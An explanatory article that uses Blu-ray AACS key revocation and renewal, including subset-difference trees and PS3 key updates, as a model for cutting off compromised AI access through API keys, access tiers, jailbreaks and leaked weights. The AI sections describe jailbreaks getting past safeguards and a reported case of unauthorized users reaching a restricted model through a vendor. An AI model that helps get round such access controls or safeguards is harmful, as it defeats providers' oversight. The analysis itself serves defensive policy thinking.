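# Blu-ray key revocation as a model for cutting off compromised access to AI systems

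## What does it mean to revoke access, and what is there to revoke in an AI system?

Key revocation means making a secret key stop working. Film studios rely on it to protect Blu-ray discs, and it affects even people who own old hardware. On 18 March 2026, according to SlashGear's *The PS3 Just Got A New Update Two Decades After Release*, Sony released new software for the PlayStation 3, a games console and Blu-ray player launched in 2006 and discontinued in 2016. Sony describes the update only as improving system performance. But its download page, PlayStation's *PS3 system software update*, also carries a notice that the console "needs a renewed Blu-ray player encryption key" to play Blu-ray discs, and that owners get one by installing the latest version.

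Sony does not say whether this version included a new key. VGC's *The nearly 20-year-old PS3 just got another system update* suggests that Sony mainly wanted to hinder people who modify their consoles, and treats a new key as a possibility. Either way, the notice describes an ongoing arrangement in which even an honest owner who never updates the console will eventually be unable to play new films.

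A company that rents out a powerful AI model can face a similar problem when someone who should not be using the model gets access to it. The company wants to cut that person off without locking everyone else out. Work on disc encryption and work on AI deployment have developed separately, so comparing them requires drawing on both.

### Keys, players and licences

Encryption uses a mathematical formula to make a file unreadable, and a key is the value needed to make it readable again. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, a case about DVD copying, the US appeals judge Newman (2001) gave much the same explanation and described keys as strings of 0s and 1s. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys. IEEE Spectrum's *Loser*, a sceptical article of January 2005 on the scheme now used for Blu-ray, gives 40 digits for a DVD key and 128 for its successor. A computer can try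 all of the about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-digit keys, but not the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ (2¹²⁸) possible 128-digit keys.

The film on a disc is encrypted, so a player has to contain a key. The studios give keys only to manufacturers that sign a licence. Under the DVD licence, Newman explains, manufacturers paid an administrative fee, promised to keep the keys confidential, and had to stop the film data from passing to a recording device. So the key both decrypts the film and lets the licensing body control who may build players. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a 2005 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that the Blu-ray scheme would be good at controlling who builds players but would not stop people sharing films.

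A Blu-ray player's key is hard to keep secret because it has to be stored inside a machine that the viewer owns and can take apart.

### Revocation and renewal

Some keys eventually leak, and revocation targets those keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) describes how producers alter new discs so that those discs no longer work with the compromised player's keys. (AACS, the Advanced Access Content System, is the encryption and licensing scheme on Blu-ray discs.) The benefit depends on how quickly producers do this. The revocation lag is the time between a compromise and when the compromised access stops working, and during the lag the leaked key opens new discs as well as old ones.

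Renewal gives honest owners a new key when theirs has expired or the licensing body has revoked it. Sony's PlayStation 3 notice is about renewal. A 2007 case involved both revocation and renewal. After keys leaked from InterVideo's program for playing high-definition discs on a PC, the licensing body deactivated them, and InterVideo's parent company, Corel, offered customers a free patch. An article on the Fox News site (2015) quotes the licensing body's chairman on the deactivation and reports Corel's warning that anyone who skipped the patch would be unable to play high-definition discs. Owners of stand-alone players didn't have to do anything, because their keys had not leaked.

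Revocation and renewal are separate capabilities, although to a viewer they look like a single software update. The history of the DVD shows what happens when a scheme has revocation on paper but no practical means of renewal.

### Why the DVD scheme could not cut anyone off

The DVD's encryption, the Content Scramble System (CSS), dates from 1996, and its designers provided for revocation. Coleman describes the mechanism in *Digital Rights Management Systems and Key Revocation*, a University of Washington course paper. Each disc has its own disc key and carries a table of 409 copies of it, each encrypted under a different player key. A player uses its own key to decrypt one copy, then uses the disc key to unlock the film. To revoke a player key, the studio leaves the corresponding copy out of the table on new discs, so a player that relies on that key can't unlock them.

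In CSS, 409 keys had to serve every DVD player in the world. According to Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), all players of a given model had the same keys. If a studio dropped one key's entry from new discs, those discs would fail on the pirate's player and on every other unit of that model, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. Princeton CITP called blacklisting in CSS "essentially useless" for this reason.

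In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager working with two people he had met online, obtained player keys from a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that strips the encryption from a DVD. Newman's opinion suggests that he wanted to watch films on Linux, which had no licensed player. CSS was a weak cipher, and other people soon recovered the remaining 400-odd player keys as well, so the studios could no longer revoke keys selectively. They could have revoked every compromised key, Coleman notes, but then no existing player would have played any new DVD. Nor could the industry realistically send new keys to millions of players with no internet connection. Cancelling the old keys would have been painful but possible if owners had been able to pick up new ones, so the system failed at renewal as much as at revocation.

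So eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, whose website was one of hundreds that had posted DeCSS. They won an injunction in 2000, and an appeals court upheld it in 2001. The order barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. It did not remove the copies already in circulation, and the trial judge acknowledged that DeCSS was still widely available online.

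AACS was the industry's attempt to improve on CSS. IEEE Spectrum described its ability to keep protecting films after being broken as central to its design. CSS had 409 player keys, while AACS had room for about two billion separate player identities by Princeton CITP's count, enough in principle to cut off one player without affecting an identical one.

Critics saw limits to revocation before the first such disc went on sale. Cancelling a key protects only future titles, because nobody can rewrite a disc that a customer has already bought. The licensing body also has to know which key to cancel. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, told IEEE Spectrum that if one person out of a million extracts a key and releases only the film, the studios may be unable to tell whose key it was. Independent Security Evaluators added that someone who has worked out how to break one unit of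 a model can often break the next with little extra effort, so cancelling units one at a time may achieve little. That firm was evaluating a different protection design, which it preferred to AACS alone, so its criticism deserves slightly less weight. Princeton CITP, which had no design to recommend, reached the same view on the first two points.

### Four things that can be compromised in an AI system

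Most commercial AI models run on the provider's servers rather than the customer's hardware. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, likens this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because the user can work with the model without getting the information needed to rebuild it. The provider can monitor how people use the model, block those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. A developer that gives people a copy to run on their own hardware has no direct way to monitor them. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now several generations old, and providers' controls have changed a good deal since, but this difference between hosted models and local copies remains.

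Shevlane divides a developer's controls into controls on use and controls that prevent people from modifying or reproducing the model. Controls on use may be procedural (who can log in, and for what purpose) or part of the software (what the model refuses to do). API keys and accounts are procedural controls, and safeguards are software controls. Keeping the weights private prevents modification and reproduction, and any of these controls can fail while the others still work.

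| What is compromised | Who holds the secret | Where the model runs | Does the provider see each use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The customer, and now whoever copied it | The provider's servers | Yes, but under the customer's name |
| Account or access tier | The approved user, who may have shared the login | The provider's servers or a partner's | Usually, though a partner may stand in between |
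| Safeguards (a jailbreak) | Nobody: there is no secret | Usually the provider's servers | Yes, mixed in with ordinary requests |
| Model weights | Whoever has a copy of the file | Any sufficiently powerful hardware | No, once a copy runs elsewhere |

An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another, and an API key is a secret string sent with each request to identify the customer. It is the closest thing in AI to a player key. Both are short secrets issued by the party that wants to control access. But a player cannot decrypt a film without its key, while an AI provider's server only checks the API key to decide whether to answer the request.

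An access tier is a level of permission that opens stronger models or looser safeguards to approved users. Like permission to use an account, it can end up in the wrong hands even if no key or password leaks online. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for a limited number of companies to test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on documents and one unnamed person, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Two days later, Fortune (2026) relayed that the group had got in partly through a member who was a contractor for Anthropic, that it still had access, and that it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through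 one of its vendors' environments. If the reporting is right, the revocation lag was already weeks or close to it, even for a model that Anthropic had tried to restrict to a few companies. Seeing requests doesn't help a developer much until someone notices that an unauthorized person is sending them.

"Jailbreak" means different things for consoles and for AI systems. Console owners use it for altering their machines to run software the manufacturer has not approved. Sony responds with updates, and VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) shows how frequent these can be. In AI, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it does not change the model on the server. It is clearer to call the altered machine a modified console and keep "jailbreak" for the AI case.

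A jailbreak may come from a paying customer who uses a valid API key to make a prohibited request. The provider has no stolen credential to cancel, and if it closes the account, the same prompt may still work from another one.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. Shevlane stresses that this file is both information and a tool, because people can copy and share it like any document and also run it on a suitable computer. A leaked weights file differs from a leaked Blu-ray player key because the file is itself the thing being protected. Shevlane observes that a developer who shares information cannot later take it back, and that recipients can pass it on. This argument is about deliberate sharing, but it applies equally to stolen copies.

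Partial restrictions have not helped much. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot model, DialoGPT, but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. Users could find substitutes online. Shevlane mentions an arrangement closer to the PlayStation's, in which locally run software needs a time-limited licence key that the developer can decline to renew, but thinks it is probably less secure than hosting the model.

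### Three questions for each case

A Blu-ray player resembles both ends of that table. A licensing body issues its keys and can cancel them, much as a provider can cancel an API key. But the player works in private, like a copied model, and the studio can't see what it plays. Revocation may still work because the owner wants future films, and the studio can press those discs so that revoked keys can't decrypt them.

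The first question to ask about any compromised access is whether there is a secret to cancel. A Blu-ray player has one in its keys, but cancelling them is practical only if the licensing body can find out which keys leaked and not too many innocent owners share them. CSS failed to meet the second condition because too many innocent owners shared the same keys.

The provider's leverage comes from the user's need for something further. A collector who only rewatches old discs can ignore revocation indefinitely, but the studio gets another chance to refuse anyone who wants new releases with each disc it puts out. A user of a hosted AI model needs the provider for every request, so the provider can refuse at each one.

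When a studio revokes a player's keys, the owner can generally still play discs made before the change and keep any films already copied from them. Someone cut off from an AI system may be left with a few saved answers or with the entire model.

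## How does a Blu-ray disc lock out a player whose keys have leaked?

If the keys of one Blu-ray player leak, the studios want their next film to play on every other player but not for anyone using the leaked keys. Many players never go online, and the only reliable way to reach them is through the next disc their owner buys. So the disc itself has to lock out the leaked keys, and it has to do so using the keys that the manufacturer put into each player at the factory.

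### Encrypting for everyone except a few

Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption. One sender transmits the same message to a large audience, and only the members the sender has chosen can decrypt it. Sui (2008), in *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems*, a thesis on the cryptography of AACS, traces the phrase to a 1993 paper by Fiat and Naor. Their schemes stayed secure as long as no more than k excluded people pooled their keys, where k was a number the designer picked. The length of the transmission grew faster than the square of k, and Sui judges that the schemes were impractical for any reasonable k.

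A further difficulty is that a disc player cannot record past transmissions and adjust to them. It has only its original settings and the current transmission, which is the disc being played. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) addresses devices with this limitation, known as stateless receivers. Lotspiech, an IBM researcher, used a disc player as the example in a text for the Internet Research Task Force.

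Pay-TV boxes are usually connected, unlike a disc player, which could go ten years without receiving a key change. Some pay-TV schemes therefore replace the keys of all remaining subscribers each time the operator removes one. The operator also needs a way to update any box that was off during the change.

### From the player's keys to the film

AACS LA is the body that licenses AACS, issues its keys and decides which ones to revoke. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) gives the rules for the first half of the process, and Sui explains how the rest fits together. A player opens a disc in five steps:

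1. The player starts from its device keys, a set of secret keys, each 128 bits (binary digits) long, that AACS LA issued and the manufacturer stored in the machine.
2. It reads the Media Key Block, the data on each disc from which every player not yet revoked can compute the key to that disc. The block is a list of entries, each meant for a particular group of players. The player finds the entry for a group it belongs to and uses a device key to calculate that group's processing key.
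3. With the processing key it decrypts the entry, which gives the media key. All working players arrive at the same media key, though they may use different entries to get there.
4. It combines the media key with the Volume Identifier, a number on the disc, to produce the volume key.
5. The volume key decrypts the title key, and the title key decrypts the film.

The media key saves space. The studio encrypts the film once, and the disc carries many encrypted copies of this short key rather than a full copy of the film for each group of players. The volume key guards against copied discs. Home recorders can't write to the area that holds the Volume Identifier, so someone who copies all the other data onto a blank disc still lacks a number that the player needs. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Blu-ray Disc Pre-recorded Book* (2012) sets out the format of each of these items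 on a Blu-ray disc.

Keys that come earlier in the chain are more useful to a pirate. Princeton CITP ranks device keys as the most useful, because they open any disc that the player could open, and title keys as the least useful, because each opens a single film. A processing key falls in between, because it opens only discs that have an entry for its group of players. In early 2007, that apparently meant every disc on the market.

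The Media Key Block includes a known number encrypted with the media key, so a player can check that it has worked out the right key. The block ends with AACS LA's digital signature, which players have to verify, so a pirate can't substitute a home-made block. AACS LA raises the version number at the front of the block each time it changes the set of revoked players.

In many stand-alone players, the device keys yield only a precursor of the media key, which the player has to combine with another value from outside the Media Key Block. AACS LA added this step so that keys stolen from a stand-alone player would not work directly in another type of product, such as a PC program.

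### Eight players on a tree

AACS LA excludes players in step 2, by choosing which groups get an entry. Sui describes two crude ways to do this. One is to give every player its own key. A disc that excludes one player out of eight then needs seven entries, and a disc that permits a million players needs a million. The other is to create a key for every possible group of players and give each player the keys of all the groups it belongs to. One entry is then always enough, but each of the eight players must store 128 keys, and every additional player doubles that number.

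A scheme released in 2000, mainly for DVD-Audio discs, fell between these extremes. It arranged keys in a table and gave each player one key from every column. Sui illustrates it with a table of two columns and three rows, whose six keys serve nine players. If two players' keys leak, that may expose four of the six keys. The disc can no longer use those four, so two uncompromised players that hold only those keys also stop working. The real table was much larger and the risk to any one owner was small, but that risk rose with each revocation.

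Naor and colleagues used a tree instead. In a tree of eight players, numbered 1 to 8, each player is a leaf. The players form four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), the pairs form two halves (1–4 and 5–8), and the halves form the whole group, which is the root.

The simpler method, called complete-subtree, gives every group in the draw its own key. Player 3 stores four keys: its own and those for groups 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. Before any revocation, the disc needs one entry, encrypted with the key for 1–8. To revoke player 3, AACS LA would have to avoid using any of those four keys. The largest groups left are 1–2, player 4 alone, and 5–8, so the disc needs three entries.

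AACS uses the second method, subset-difference, in which a group is every player in one part of the tree except those in a smaller part inside it. "All eight except player 3" is one such group, so the disc needs only one entry to lock out player 3. If the keys of players 3 and 6 both leak, the disc needs two entries (players 1–4 except 3, and players 5–8 except 6), while the simpler method needs four.

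| Players revoked | Entries with complete-subtree | Entries with subset-difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (1–2; 4; 5–8) | 1 (all except 3) |
| 3 and 6 | 4 (1–2; 4; 5; 7–8) | 2 (1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6) |
| 3 and 4 | 2 (1–2; 5–8) | 1 (all except 3–4) |
| 1 and 3 | 3 (2; 4; 5–8) | 3 (2; 4; 5–8) |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 3 (2; 3–4; 7–8) | 2 (1–4 except 1; 5–8 except 5–6) |

The positions of the revoked players matter as well as their number. Players 3 and 4 are a neighbouring pair, so a single hole removes both. Players 1 and 3 are close together but not a pair, which is the worst arrangement for two revocations. If AACS LA gives a manufacturer a continuous block of positions, it can revoke the whole block with about as much data as a single player. The last row is Sui's own example.

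### Why the revoked player can't work out the key

Allowing holes greatly increases the number of groups. By Sui's formula, each player in a tree with eight positions belongs to 17 groups. In a tree with two billion positions, each player would belong to more than eight billion groups, and storing a separate key for each group would take over a hundred gigabytes of secure memory.

Naor and colleagues avoid this by having players calculate most of their keys. They start with a secret value at the top of the tree and feed it into a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and infeasible to reverse. The function produces one value for the left branch, one for the right branch, and a third that serves as the key for that point in the tree. Repeating this at each branch fills the whole tree. Anyone who has the value at some point can calculate everything below it, but nothing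 above it or to the side.

Each player gets the values for the branches its own path does not take. The path to player 3 runs from the root through 1–4 and then 3–4, so player 3 gets the values for 5–8, for 1–2 and for player 4. From these it can calculate the key at every point in the tree except those on its own path.

So every player except player 3 can calculate the key at player 3's position. Player 4 already holds the value for that position. Player 1 holds the value for 3–4 and applies the function once to reach it, and player 5 holds the value for 1–4 and applies the function twice. AACS LA encrypts the media key with the key at player 3's position, so only the other seven players can open the disc. In AACS terms, the values a player stores are its device keys, and the keys it calculates from them are processing keys.

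One set of values isn't enough to revoke two players at once, because player 3 could use the entry that shuts out player 6, and player 6 could use the entry that shuts out player 3. So every group in the draw has a separate set of values with its own secret starting point. To revoke both players, AACS LA locks out player 3 with a key from the set for players 1–4, and player 6 with a key from the set for players 5–8. Player 6 has no values from the set for 1–4, so it can't help player 3, and player 3 can't help player 6 for the same reason. Naor and colleagues proved that, if the underlying ciphers are sound, this holds for any number of revoked players who pool everything they have, which removes the limit on collusion in Fiat and Naor's scheme.

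Player 3 stores three values for the whole tree, two for the 1–4 subtree, and one for the 3–4 subtree. It also stores one key for discs that revoke nobody, for a total of seven instead of 17.

A revoked player searches the entries on a new disc, finds none that applies to it, and can't compute the media key. AACS LA lets the manufacturer decide what the owner sees then, and suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician. For products that get new keys regularly, it asks manufacturers to make the update as smooth as possible.

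### The size of the real tree

For r revoked players, the subset-difference method needs at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players exist. The number is usually lower. Naor and colleagues calculated an average of at most 1.38r and found about 1.25r in simulations, while AACS LA gives 1.28r. The complete-subtree method can need up to r log₂(N/r) entries, where N is the number of positions in the tree. With two billion positions and 1,000 revoked players, the maximum is about 21,000 entries for complete-subtree and 1,999 for subset-difference.

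In exchange, each player has to store ½(log N)² + ½ log N + 1 keys, where log N is the number of levels in the tree. A tree with 2³¹ positions (about 2.1 billion) has 31 levels, so a player would need 497 keys. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, which even a cheap player can store.

Each entry in the Media Key Block takes 21 bytes, five to identify the group and 16 for the encrypted media key. At 1.28 entries per revocation, cutting off one player takes about 27 bytes. A million revocations would fill 27 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc. DVD-Audio, which used the older table scheme, reserved 3 megabytes for its block. Naor and colleagues estimated that this would hold about 10,000 revocations and calculated that subset-difference would raise the number to 250,000. Part of the gain came from revoking players in blocks. At AACS's 27 bytes each, 3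 megabytes would hold only about 110,000 scattered revocations, which is still 11 times as many as the table allowed.

The AACS specification gives each player a 31-digit binary number, which matches a tree of 2³¹ positions. According to the specification, players usually store fewer keys than such a tree implies, because AACS LA leaves the largest groups without keys. According to a reader's comment under Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), based on an article the reader had found, the keys stop at groups 22 levels high. This would split the tree into 512 independent trees (2³¹⁻²²) with about 4.2 million positions each, and every player would store 22 × 23 ÷ 2 = 253 keys.

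The general formula gives 254 for 22 levels. According to the comment, the difference arises because one position in each of the 512 trees is permanently empty. When AACS LA has no players to revoke in a tree, it can encrypt the media key for every position except the empty one, so players don't need an extra key for that case.

Sui also takes a figure of 253 keys per player from the AACS specifications and infers a tree height of 22, but found no authoritative figure for the tree's size. According to slides on the Chaos Computer Club's website, Lotspiech gave the size as 2³¹ positions, 2²² was also possible, and outsiders didn't know whether AACS LA was following the published method. The 31-digit numbers and the missing large groups are official, and 253 has good support, but 512 is a calculation that assumes a height of 22. If that height is correct, a disc may need up to 512 entries,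 or about 11 kilobytes, before AACS LA has revoked any players.

Sui thought AACS could have chosen a better trade-off between player storage and disc space. A later variant by Halevy and Shamir drops many of the groups and uses two of the remaining groups in place of each one dropped. In a tree 25 levels high, this would cut the number of keys a player must store from 326 to about 125 and at most double the number of entries on the disc. Sui considered this worthwhile because secure memory in a player costs more than space on a disc.

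The tree also has what Sui calls a single point of failure, a root secret on which all the keys depend. AACS LA has to be able to calculate every key in the system. Sui estimates that it would need about 32 gigabytes of secret starting values for a tree of 2³¹ positions, or could derive them all from one master key. A thief who obtained either could compute the key of any group, so AACS LA could not exclude the thief by choosing different groups for the next disc.

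### A second list for computers

A standalone Blu-ray player both reads the disc and decrypts the film. On a PC, the drive reads the disc, while a separate playback program holds the device keys and decrypts the film. Pirates can also exploit this separation by connecting an unlicensed program to a genuine drive.

AACS deals with this through certificates. Every licensed drive and every licensed playback program, which AACS LA calls a host, has a certificate containing an identification number and a public key. AACS LA signs each certificate. Alongside the entries for players, the Media Key Block carries two revocation lists. The Host Revocation List gives the numbers of programs that drives must reject, and the Drive Revocation List gives the numbers of drives that programs must reject.

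When someone inserts a disc, the drive compares the version number of the disc's Media Key Block with that of the list of revoked programs in its memory. If the disc's list is newer, the drive checks AACS LA's signature and stores the new list before ejecting the disc. The player program does the same with its list of revoked drives. The drive and program then exchange certificates and fresh random numbers, and each checks the other's signature and looks up the other's ID in its list. If either ID is listed, the exchange stops.

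The drive doesn't send the Volume Identifier to a program that fails this check. Without that identifier, the program can't compute the volume key, even if its device keys are valid. AACS LA can therefore cut off a program by revoking its certificate, its device keys or both.

Each list entry takes eight bytes and can cover up to 65,536 consecutive numbers. A drive has to set aside at least 32 kilobytes of permanent memory, enough for about 4,000 entries.

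Because the drive remembers the list, it is no longer a stateless receiver. Once the owner plays a single new film disc, the drive updates its list and rejects the revoked program from then on, even with discs from years earlier. A drive that only ever reads old discs keeps its old list and continues to accept the program.

This kind of revocation can affect older discs than the tree can, but it depends on the drive and program authenticating each other securely. Sui found several weaknesses in how they do this and proposed a repaired version.

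### Discs that people already own

The tree has no such memory. A disc pressed before a revocation carries an older Media Key Block, which still has an entry that the leaked keys can open. In the eight-player example, a disc from before the first revocation has one entry for the whole group, and player 3's keys will open it for as long as the disc remains readable. Revocation lag therefore does permanent harm. If the new block comes out three months after the leak, the leaked keys will always open the discs released in those three months.

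Some encryption systems limit this sort of damage through forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe even if someone later steals a long-term key. Sui looked for a way to give AACS this property but left the problem open. Customers expect a player to open any film, whenever the studio released it. If the player's keys never change, they must open old discs, so a thief who copies them can open those discs too. Some schemes protect earlier messages by changing a user's key from one period to the next, but the honest user also loses access to those messages. A player that worked this way would stop playing older films, and few people would buy it.

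New players also have to open old discs. Naor and colleagues suggested that a sender could treat every unassigned position in the tree as revoked, so that keys issued later would not open earlier messages. Film studios can't do this, because someone who buys a player in 2026 expects it to play a disc from 2006. The 2006 disc therefore needs entries that cover players that hadn't been built yet, and keys leaked from one of those players also open the old catalogue.

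AACS has one way to revoke access to a disc after its sale, and it requires an internet connection. A studio can leave a title's key off the disc, so that the player has to request it from a server. If the disc's Media Key Block is out of date, the server can send a newer one along with the title key. The player then has to compute a media key from each block and combine the two, which it can't do if AACS LA has revoked it since the disc's block was issued. The studio can therefore refuse access to these titles at the moment of use, much as a company that hosts an AI model can, but it can't do this for an ordinary film, whose title key is on the disc.

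AACS LA can also revoke a film. Discs carry a signed list of revoked titles. A licensed player stores the latest version of the list and must stop playback if the disc is on it. This does affect discs already sold and is useful against unauthorised releases. It doesn't help with leaked keys, because a pirate who writes a decryption program can leave out the check.

Title keys are harder to deal with than device keys because they belong to a film, not a player. If someone publishes a title key, anyone with a disc that uses it can decrypt the film without any device keys. The studio can choose a new title key for later pressings, but discs already in shops and homes keep the old one. A decrypted film is an ordinary video file that needs no key, so revoking the player it came from has no effect on it.

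## Why does a PlayStation 3 need a new Blu-ray key every year or so?

AACS LA can exclude any player from new discs, but it also needs a way to get new keys to honest owners. The DVD industry never had one. The PlayStation 3 gets new keys through software updates, which Sony still tells owners to install 20 years after the console went on sale.

### One update a year

Sony released version 4.90 of the PS3's software in February 2023, 4.91 in February 2024, 4.92 in March 2025 and 4.93 on 18 March 2026. On 10 November 2026, PlayStation's download page still listed 4.93 as the latest version.

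Sony describes all four updates in the same words, as improving system performance. The page's notice about renewing the Blu-ray key isn't tied to a particular update, so owners know they need current software to have a current key, but not which updates included a new one.

According to the page *Renewing the AACS encryption key* in the console's manual, a key "expires in 12 to 18 months and must be renewed", and owners may have to renew it at other times too. The console displays a message when the key needs renewing, and installing the latest software renews it automatically.

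The claim that these updates target modified consoles comes from the press, not Sony. PlayStation LifeStyle's *PS3 Gets Surprise System Update 4.93 for March 2026* (2026) presents it as fact, while VGC calls it likely. MP1st's *PS3 Gets New System Update 4.93, Required to Keep Blu-ray Drive Working* also states as fact that 4.93 contains a new Blu-ray key, which Sony hasn't confirmed either.

The timing of the PS3's updates gives some support to the explanation that they renew its Blu-ray key. When Sony was trying to stop people modifying the PlayStation 5 in late 2026, VGC counted four updates in six weeks. The PS3 gets one a year, about as often as a key lasting 12 to 18 months would need replacing. A single update can, however, both renew the key and block modifications.

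### What it means for a key to expire

Manufacturers of Blu-ray players sign AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), which defines "expiring" a key as making it unable to open protected films, whether the key has leaked or reached the end of its term. AACS LA expires keys through the Media Key Block on new discs, so a player's owner notices only after inserting one.

The agreement sets a timetable for expiring shared key sets, which are device keys common to many copies of a player. AACS LA expires each set in the first regularly scheduled Media Key Block that falls at least 17 months after it delivered the set to the manufacturer.

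The 17 months start when the manufacturer receives the keys, not when the owner installs them. Suppose AACS LA delivers a shared set on 1 January 2025, and the manufacturer includes it in an update that March. The set is due to expire from 1 June 2026, and the next scheduled block comes out in July. An owner who installs the update straight away gets about 16 months of use from the set, while one who waits until February 2026 gets only five. With a yearly update, the next set would be available in March 2026, four months before the old one stopped opening new discs.

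A manufacturer that uses shared key sets must provide a way to replace the keys before they expire, which the agreement calls Proactive Renewal. It does this through a Periodic Update, which must not be "unduly burdensome" for the owner. The agreement's example is downloading software from a website. After the update, the player must be able to use only the new set. The new set still opens old films, just as a newly built player's keys do.

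AACS LA will expire the old keys whether or not players have received new ones, so manufacturers don't have to make sure that every player gets its new keys within 18 months. The agreement includes a warning that if manufacturers are late, their customers' players will no longer play films.

A manufacturer that replaces a player's keys must also install the earlier updates designed for that player, so an owner can't take the new key and skip the security fixes. If this rule covers the PS3, an update that renews its key would also include any earlier changes Sony made to hinder modification, so the two explanations in the press are compatible.

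Scheduled expiry also works against leaks that AACS LA never discovers. If someone secretly copies a shared set, that set stops opening new discs in about a year and a half. The protection is limited because someone who can copy one set may be able to copy its replacement. It also requires every honest owner to keep updating, including those whose players never leaked anything.

### Shared and unique key sets

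A manufacturer can avoid the timetable by buying a unique key set for each player. These sets have no scheduled expiry, but they cost more. AACS LA labels them "Enhanced Robustness", which suggests that players must protect them more strongly.

| | Unique key sets | Shared key sets |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the keys | One player | Many copies of a player |
| Price, for players that also need a host certificate | $0.10 per player | $3,500 a year for up to 100,000 copies, rising to a maximum of $60,000 |
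| Order size | 1,000 to 50,000 sets | 1 to 10 sets |
| Scheduled expiry | None | From 17 months after delivery |
| Who has to act if AACS LA expires a set | The owner of that player | Every owner whose player still has that set |

These prices come from a schedule last revised in 2009. A manufacturer making a million players in a year would pay $100,000 for unique sets or $12,000 for shared ones. For ten million players, it would pay $1 million or $30,000. Each order also carries a $500 charge, which adds up faster with unique sets because they are limited to 50,000 per order.

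AACS LA permits shared sets only in players that can receive new keys, even after the old ones have expired. Without this rule, shared sets could bring back the flaw that made revocation useless on DVDs. An expired set still affects many innocent owners, but they can get their access back.

It isn't publicly known whether the PS3 uses shared or unique keys, but the evidence points to shared ones. The 12 to 18 months in Sony's manual closely match the timetable for shared sets, and unique sets have no such timetable. PlayStation also offers a general update file that owners can install from a USB drive without connecting the console to the internet, and it would be hard to deliver a different key set to each console this way. Neither point is conclusive, since Sony could have stored several unique sets in each console at the factory and used updates to switch between them.

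### Expiry ahead of schedule

The manual's remark about "other times" has a parallel in the agreement, which lets AACS LA expire a key early for a limited number of reasons. It can act if the key:

- has become public, or someone has stolen or extracted it;
- turns up in more players than it should;
- comes from a player that someone has used to extract or distribute secret keys;
- is about to leak because of a weakness that someone can demonstrate;
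- belongs to a component that went missing on its way to a customer;
- is the subject of an order from a court, the US National Security Agency or another government authority.

A manufacturer can also agree to the expiry. AACS LA may not expire keys just to punish a manufacturer for breaking the contract in some other way.

Before expiring a key, AACS LA usually has to ask the manufacturer, which has 15 days to reply. If the manufacturer doesn't reply, AACS LA sends a second notice allowing ten more days, after which silence counts as consent. A manufacturer that objects can go to an arbitrator, who tries to decide within a month. Whoever wants the key expired has to prove that one of the permitted reasons applies.

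If the key is shared, honest owners get time to update. AACS LA holds back the new Media Key Block for 60 days, and studios then wait another 30 days before selling discs that carry it. During these three months, the manufacturer must make a good-faith effort to replace the keys in a "substantial majority" of the affected players. If the manufacturer is working on a repair, AACS LA can add up to 90 days, for a total of six months. Shops can keep selling discs with the old block throughout.

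This design delays the revocation of a shared key by at least three months, on top of the time needed to detect the leak and agree on what to do. AACS LA could shorten the delay, but new films would then fail to play for more owners who had done nothing wrong.

The manufacturer must also certify, within ten days of receiving the new block, that its product with the expired keys can no longer play protected films.

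### What a console without the update can still play

Reports on the PS3 updates disagree about what happens if an owner skips one. According to Insider Gaming, no discs will run until the owner installs update 4.93. MP1st warns that the console may stop playing films and games from discs, and is unsure whether DVDs and CDs are affected. HotHardware's *Sony Drops Surprise PS3 Update And It's Required To Keep Blu-Ray Working* also lists games among the affected discs. What Hi-Fi?'s *Still using a PlayStation 3 to watch Blu-rays?* says the console would be unable to play Blu-ray discs without the previous update, 4.92.

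Other coverage of 4.92 described a smaller effect. Siliconera described it as limited to films, and Notebookcheck as limited to new releases. Outsider Gaming said explicitly that games and older Blu-rays would still play.

The design of the discs supports this second group, because expiring a key doesn't alter discs that studios have already pressed. PS3 games come on Blu-ray discs too, but Sony's manual describes AACS as protection for films and mentions renewal only for video discs. Some of the confusion may come from a separate warning on PlayStation's download page that certain games need newer system software. DVDs use CSS, which has no renewal, and ordinary music CDs aren't encrypted.

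Owners' accounts also fit this. In the forum thread *To Play This BD, You Must Renew* (2009), a PS3 owner described getting the renewal message after inserting a newly bought copy of *Angels & Demons*. In *CyberLink PowerDVD 9.6 AACS License Key Update Issue* (2012), a Dell customer described a similar problem on a PC. A film released a few days earlier triggered a warning that new movies might not play without an update, while every other Blu-ray the customer tried worked normally. These are only anecdotes, and the second involves a different player, but in both cases the trouble began with a new disc.

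So a PS3 without the latest update should still play games, DVDs and any Blu-ray film whose block predates the expiry of the console's key. The film's release date is only a rough guide, because a new edition of an old film can carry a new block, and a recent film may be on discs that the studio prepared before the change. Outsider Gaming's claim that films from 2025 onwards fail without 4.92 is therefore probably too precise.

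PCs may be an exception, because a drive that has read a newer disc might then reject a revoked playback program even with an old disc.

### What renewal depends on

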